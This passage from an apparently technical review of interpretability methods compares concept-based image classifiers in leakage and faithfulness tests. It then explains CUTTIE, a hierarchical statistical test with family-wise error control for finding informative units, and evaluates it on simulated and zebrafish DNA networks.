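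### Does a tree reduce leakage?

To test for leakage, Wang and Paschke replaced the real concepts with random dictionary phrases. A flat model can still classify images well with these phrases, because their similarity scores preserve much of the information in CLIP's embedding. The embedding has 512 numbers, so 512 independent weighted sums of them are enough to recover it completely, whatever the phrases mean. Wang and Paschke argue that each node of a CFM needs its own large set of random phrases, so the total must be about m times as large.

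| Dataset | Flat, random phrases | Flat, real concepts | CFM, random phrases | CFM, real concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 79.15% | 84.62% | 72.76% | 84.60% |
| CUB | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 69.86% | 64.89% | 70.79% |

The flat model on CIFAR-10 lost less than two points when its concepts became meaningless, so its accuracy is no evidence that it relies on what the concepts mean. The CFM lost 15 points, so its accuracy depends more on having suitable concepts, but it still reached 76% with random phrases, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On TinyImageNet, it kept more than nine tenths of its accuracy.

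The reduction seems to come from the small number of concepts at each node. When Wang and Paschke gave every node as many random phrases as the whole flat model had, the CFM's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. Limiting the number of concepts in a flat model also reduced its accuracy with random phrases. Unlike a flat model, a tree can impose this limit at each node and still have a long list of concepts overall.

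A random tree of classes worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 as the tree based on CLIP, with 90.82% accuracy compared with 92.26%. On TinyImageNet the random tree was much worse, at 60.35% against 71.24%. So good accuracy does not show that the tree is meaningful, at least when the number of classes is small.

HiCEMs have a different problem with leakage. Naming the sub-concepts makes some of the hidden information visible, such as which digit is in the picture. But each concept still has an embedding of 16 numbers, which can carry more information than the names of its sub-concepts. On the digit-sum task, a HiCEM trained without sub-concept labels was 93% accurate, slightly better than the one trained with them (92%). A HiCEM can therefore be accurate whether or not its sub-concepts match their names. Hill and colleagues do not test their models with random concepts.

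### Faithful to which model?

In a CFM, the path from "animal" to "cat" is part of the calculation that produces the class, so an explanation that shows this path is faithful in that respect. The concept names can still be wrong. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, one CFM activated "orange streaks", but the bird had none.

HIL-CBM's general and specific classifiers run side by side, and the specific one doesn't receive the general prediction, although the explanations suggest that the model recognises a dog and then works out the breed. On ImageNet, the two classifiers disagree about the general category in 15.6% of cases. Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 images on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM's explanations averaged 3.38 for accuracy, and LF-CBM's averaged 2.84. The raters could judge only whether an explanation fitted the image, not whether it matched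 the model's calculation.

None of these models can replace a test of an existing network. If a hospital already uses a classifier for lung scans, a HiCEM trained on the same scans is a second classifier. As with the decision trees of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, the two may agree on nearly every patient and still rely on different features, even if the hospital trains the HiCEM to copy the older classifier's outputs.

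These models do not fully explain even their own predictions. All of them start with features from a large pretrained image network, such as CLIP. The concept hierarchy describes how the model uses these features, but not how the pretrained network computed them from the pixels.

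## CUTTIE: testing clusters of units from the top of a tree down

The hierarchies that HINT and SAEs find in trained networks come without error rates, so an analyst can't tell how many of the results are due to chance. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* presents a statistical procedure called CUTTIE (Cluster-tree Unit Top-down Testing of Independence with Error control). It searches each layer for units that carry information about the target, the quantity that the network learned to predict. Unlike the studies discussed so far, the paper also compares a tree of tests with flat tests on data where the correct answer is known.

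### Earlier tests for units and concepts

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) starts from a single unit and looks for the concept it detects best. Its method, INVERT, needs images with concept labels, but not the outlines that network dissection requires. It scores each concept by ROC-AUC (AUC for short), which measures how well the unit's responses separate images with the concept from images without it. A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether the responses to the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

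A network's output units make a good test because each one stands for a known class. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the classes correctly, while network dissection named 19% to 20%. This gap may be partly because the researchers had to give network dissection rectangular boxes instead of true outlines.

INVERT's significance test is weaker evidence than its AUC. On ImageNet, INVERT can choose from 1,473 concepts (1,000 classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet), and it tests the best one at the 5% level. If a unit responded at random, about 74 of these concepts would pass, so the best one would almost certainly pass. Bykov and colleagues also don't correct for the number of units.

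The labels also depend on the list of concepts. INVERT first labelled one unit "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Most units in four ImageNet networks matched a single class better than any broader category, which fits the doubts about HINT's general "animal" units.

Teneggi and Sulam test a different link, between the network's output and concepts that a user has named. Their tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth starts at K₀ = 1 and changes with each observation:

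Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ),

where v is the fraction staked and κ, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. In the marginal test, the payoff compares the observed pairs of output and concept values from two photographs with the same pairs after swapping the concept values. If the output is independent of the concept, swapping makes no systematic difference and the game is fair. A bettor in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, so the test rejects the null hypothesis when that happens.

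Stronger dependence usually leads to earlier rejection, so the order of rejection ranks the concepts. A test that stakes half its wealth on each bet reaches a wealth of 20 after 17 bets if the payoff is a steady 0.4, and after 62 bets if it is a steady 0.1.

When testing several concepts, Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings. With 20 concepts and a 5% limit, the first concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. In a simulation with 100 repetitions, the marginal test flagged an irrelevant concept less than 5% of the time. The conditional test must generate realistic values of one concept given the others, which is feasible for about 20 concepts but much harder for hundreds of units.

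### Scoring and clustering the units

CUTTIE first scores every unit on every input. The score is either the unit's activation, taken as its strongest response anywhere in the input, or its relevance to the output. Relevance is computed with concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022).

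CRP divides the network's output for one class among the units that contributed to it, and each unit's share is its relevance. If the output is 2a₁ − a₂, and the activations are a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the relevances are 6 and −1. CRP then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, working backwards layer by layer. An analyst can keep only one unit's relevance and follow it back to the input to get a map of the parts of the input that contribute to the output through that unit. In the paper's example, "fur" is more relevant than "eye" to the prediction "dog". But an analyst can't tell from a unit's relevance what concept the unit represents.

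A unit that the later layers don't use can still have a high activation, but its relevance will be zero. CUTTIE removes such units before testing relevance scores.

CUTTIE then builds the tree, using separate data. The distance between two units is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. CUTTIE repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, taking the distance between clusters to be the distance between their least correlated pair of units. The units in a small cluster are therefore all strongly correlated with one another.

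For each cluster C that it reaches, CUTTIE tests the null hypothesis

Y ⊥ S_C | S_rest,

where Y is the target, S_C the scores of the units in the cluster and S_rest the scores of the other units in the layer. Rejecting it means that the cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. Y is the measured target and not the network's prediction of it, which matters for what counts as an error.

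| | INVERT | Teneggi and Sulam | CUTTIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation tested | Unit and concept | Network output and concept | Cluster of units and target |
| Adjustment for other variables | None | Other listed concepts, in the conditional test | Other units in the layer |
| Error control | 5% for each test | FDR over the concepts | FWER over the clusters |
| When concepts get names | Before testing | Before testing | After testing |

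### Correlating the residuals

CUTTIE needs a conditional independence test for each cluster. It uses the generalised covariance measure (GCM), introduced by Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Rane and colleagues used the same kind of test to check ICON's results on brain scans. For a single unit, it has four steps:

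1. Predict the target from the scores of the other units, and record the residual for each input, meaning the difference between the actual and predicted values.
2. Predict the unit's score from the other units in the same way, and record these residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each input i to get a product Rᵢ.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

T = √n × (average of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ).

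If the unit adds nothing, the two residuals should be uncorrelated and T should behave like a standard normal variable. For example, with 400 inputs, an average product of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.2, T is 20 × 0.03/0.2 = 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

To test a cluster, CUTTIE calculates T for every pair of a unit in the cluster and a class, adjusting only for units outside the cluster. It then compares the largest absolute value with the largest values from simulated normal variables that have the same correlations. This comparison accounts for large clusters having more chances to produce an extreme value.

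The test is valid only if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the product should be far below 0.0001. Suppose the target and a unit both rise with the square of another unit's score, but the regressions fit only straight lines. Both sets of residuals then contain the curve that the lines missed, so the test can flag the unit even though it adds no information about the target beyond the other unit's score.

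Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters prove that if a test keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible continuous distribution, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real effect. In their proof, they hide one variable in the distant digits of another. For example, if one unit scores 7 and another scores 0.42, changing the second score to 0.42000007 barely alters it but stores the first score in its last digit. The first unit then adds no information beyond the second, and no test can reliably distinguish this case from the original using the data.

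GCM also misses some combinations of units. If the target follows the earlier either-or rule for A and B, the residual products average zero. Testing A and B as a cluster doesn't help, because CUTTIE's statistic still relates each unit to the target separately. The test would therefore miss the rule at every level of the tree. A possible remedy is to add the product of A and B as another score. Shah and Peters allow such additions if the analyst chooses them without looking at the data.

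### Error control with eight units

CUTTIE tests a cluster only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the one above it. With M units in the layer and a limit of α on the family-wise error rate (FWER), it rejects the null hypothesis for a cluster of size |C| if

p ≤ α × |C| / M.

For eight units and a limit of 5%, this gives:

| Cluster size | Largest p-value for rejection | Result if p = 0.01 |
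|---|---|---|
| 8 (the root) | 0.05 | Rejected |
| 4 | 0.025 | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.0125 | Rejected |
| 1 | 0.00625 | Not rejected |

A p-value of 0.01 is thus enough for a pair but not for a single unit.

To see why the FWER stays below 5%, suppose that only unit 1 carries information. A false rejection can then happen only in a cluster without unit 1. The first such clusters that CUTTIE can reach on its way down are unit 2, the pair of units 3 and 4, and the group of units 5 to 8. The probabilities of a false rejection there are at most 0.00625, 0.0125 and 0.025, which add up to 0.04375. Further errors below these clusters don't raise the FWER, which is the probability of at least one false rejection.

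The same reasoning works for any tree. The first uninformative clusters on the way down never overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M and their error probabilities to at most α. If the whole layer is uninformative, the first error must occur at the root, where the error probability is at most 5%. These limits hold even if the tests are correlated, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives general conditions for error control in step-by-step testing and uses them to improve an earlier version of this tree method.

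Statisticians first developed the procedure for linear models. In *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013), Mandozzi and Bühlmann use it when variables outnumber observations. They select promising variables on one half of the data, test clusters on the other half, and combine the results of many random splits. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) uses a tree for the input variables of a predictive model. CUTTIE applies the idea to units inside a network.

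CUTTIE does not use one refinement from linear models. Mandozzi and Bühlmann would test the two units of an informative pair at 0.0125 each instead of 0.00625, because in a linear model at least one of the two must have an effect. That need not be true under conditional independence. If two units are exact copies, the pair can be informative even though neither unit adds anything to the other. Both single-unit null hypotheses are then true, and testing at 0.0125 could allow too many errors, so CUTTIE keeps the limit of 0.00625.

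### A simulation with planted motifs

The researchers generated random DNA sequences of 512 letters and 32 motifs, which are short patterns of eight letters. Each motif had a 30% chance of appearing in a sequence. The target consisted of four values, called classes. Each class value rose by 1 for every motif present from its own set of four, with random noise added. The network had one unit for each motif, and the units fell into four groups:

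| Units | Does the motif affect the target? | Does the network use the unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No |
| 17–24 (shortcuts) | No | Yes |
| 25–32 | No | No |

With activations, the correct result is units 1 to 16. With relevance scores, it is generally units 1 to 8, because units 9 to 16 have zero relevance.

The researchers used samples of 200 to 4,000 sequences, with 200 repetitions for each setting. They built the tree on one half of the data and tested it on the other. They compared CUTTIE with three flat methods:

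- The flat conditional test applies GCM to each unit given all the others and uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of units.
- The marginal test does the same without adjusting for the other units.
- Top-k ranking selects the units with the largest average absolute scores and offers no error control.

CUTTIE's FWER stayed close to 5% in all versions of the simulation. With 200 repetitions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 5% is hard to distinguish from 7%. In the simplest version, where motifs appeared independently, CUTTIE detected nearly all informative clusters with 2,000 sequences or more. Single units were the hardest to detect. In another version, the units sometimes missed their motif or responded to a similar pattern that had no effect, which reduced CUTTIE's power.

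These results don't show what happens if the regressions are wrong. The researchers used linear regressions, and nearly all relations between the simulated scores and the target were linear. In a trained network, units can depend on one another in more complicated ways.

Top-k ranking selected at least one wrong unit in almost every repetition, even in the simplest version. The design makes this unavoidable because the motifs are equally common and the network gives equal weight to every unit it uses, so the ranking is no better than random. With relevance scores, the chance of drawing exactly the right eight units from the 16 that the network uses is 1 in 12,870. Top-k found about half of the correct units at every sample size. A comparison in which some units had larger effects than others would better show how rankings perform in practice.

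### When two units are nearly the same

The tree helped most clearly when units were redundant. In this version, units 1 to 4 each had a partner among units 5 to 8, and the correlation between the partners' motifs was 0.9. CUTTIE found either the pair itself or one of its units in almost every case, at all sample sizes. The flat conditional test needed at least 2,000 sequences to do as well.

Once a unit's partner is known, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the unit's variance remains for a test of that unit alone to use. A test of the pair keeps the information that the two units share.

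The tree did not increase the power to detect single units, which both methods found reliably only with 2,000 sequences for activations and 4,000 for relevance scores. It cannot increase that power, because CUTTIE applies the same threshold to a single unit as the Bonferroni correction does and also requires every cluster above the unit to pass. A flat test has the further advantage that it can use the data CUTTIE sets aside for clustering. With small samples, CUTTIE can show that at least one of two similar units is informative, even when there is too little data to tell which one.

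The simulated pairs are also a favourable case, because both partners raise the same class value. When CUTTIE tests a pair, it doesn't adjust either unit for its partner, so a unit's apparent effect is its own effect plus 0.9 times its partner's, or 1.9. If the partner lowered the value by 1 instead, the apparent effect would be only 0.1. The pair would be harder to detect than either unit given the other, and CUTTIE could stop at the pair and miss units that the flat conditional test would find. The appendix describes another statistic that accounts for correlations between units and should reduce this problem, but the paper does not evaluate it.

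An analyst could also get much of the benefit without a full tree, by grouping strongly correlated units at a fixed cut-off and testing each group once. In this simulation, that would give four pairs and 24 single units. A Bonferroni correction for 28 tests sets a limit of 0.0018 for each, which is somewhat stricter than CUTTIE's limit of 0.0031 for a pair. With CUTTIE, the analyst also doesn't have to choose the cut-off in advance. The paper doesn't include this baseline, so the experiment shows the value of testing clusters more clearly than the value of arranging them in a hierarchy.

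### When is a shortcut an error?

In the last version, the motifs of the shortcut units had a correlation of 0.5 with motifs that affect the target. Once the samples were large enough, the marginal test selected false units in almost every repetition, but CUTTIE's FWER stayed near 5%. The flat conditional test also protects against these errors, because it uses GCM with a Bonferroni correction. As with ICON, adjusting for other variables is enough to prevent them, without a hierarchy.

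With relevance scores and at least 2,000 sequences, CUTTIE selected shortcut units 21 to 24. Their motifs tend to appear with the motifs of units 9 to 12, which affect the target. CUTTIE had removed units 9 to 12 before testing because they have zero relevance, so the shortcut units were the best available source of the missing information. The paper counts their selection as correct, which it is for the stated null hypothesis, but the shortcut motifs themselves have no effect on the target.

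The definition of an error matters even more to someone who wants to know what a network relies on. Suppose a network for lung scans uses a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, and the stamp carries no information about disease in the test data. CUTTIE is designed to leave out the stamp's unit, even though an auditor would want to find it. In the simulation, the network did use the shortcut units that top-k selected by relevance. They count as errors only because CUTTIE tests for information about the true target.

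So CUTTIE with relevance scores finds units that are both informative and used by the network, which helps in studying the biology the network has learned. It is not a general test of reliance. Replacing the measured target with the network's output, as Teneggi and Sulam do, would bring it closer to such a test, but the paper doesn't try this.

### Units in a network that reads DNA

The researchers applied CUTTIE to a network with 352 units in five layers. The network takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 types of embryonic cell. Proteins called transcription factors bind to particular motifs in the DNA and help control which genes are active. On chromosomes held out of training, the network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.44 for a simpler model that counts short patterns.

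Most of the variation in accessibility is the same in every cell type. To find out what distinguishes the cell types, the researchers subtracted the average over all 12 before testing. They also arranged the cell types in a second tree, so that CUTTIE could link a unit to differences within a smaller group, such as the neural cells.

All these tests share the error limit. Each layer gets 0.005, half for the comparison of all cell types and the rest divided equally among ten smaller groups. If all 128 units in the first layer are active, a single unit needs a p-value of about 0.000002 or less to be linked to one of these groups.

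CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units. If its assumptions hold, the probability that at least one of these selections is false is at most 2.5%. An FDR limit of 5% would allow five or six false selections among 112. This is a strong guarantee for so many correlated units, but some of the assumptions are doubtful here. The researchers used the test chromosomes to choose which version of the trained network to keep, so the test data were not fully independent of the network. The proof also assumes independent inputs, but stretches of DNA from the same region may be related.

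The researchers gave the units concept names only after selecting them. For each selected unit and cell type, they took the 500 sequences with the highest relevance, used CRP maps to find recurring patterns, and looked for the closest match among 1,019 known motifs. In the first layer, one unit matched the motif of GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut, and another matched that of TP73 in the outer skin. First-layer units were mostly specific to one cell type, while related types often shared units in the middle layers.

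These matches make biological sense, but they don't show that CUTTIE selected the right units, because the paper doesn't report whether the 240 units CUTTIE left out match known motifs equally well. In the simulation, the shortcuts that top-k selected had motifs just as clear as those of the correct units. The FWER guarantee doesn't cover the units' names either.

All the experiments use DNA models, so it isn't known how well CUTTIE works on networks for images or text. The results also cover only the 1,500 most specific sequences for each cell type and may not hold for the rest of the genome.

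A selected unit also doesn't prove that its motif drives accessibility, because another property of the same region of DNA could be a confounder. DNA is unusually well suited to causal tests, though, because a researcher can replace the eight or ten letters of a motif without changing anything else. Running the network on both versions would show how much its prediction depends on the motif. To show that the motif changes accessibility in a living cell, a researcher would have to make the same edit in zebrafish DNA.
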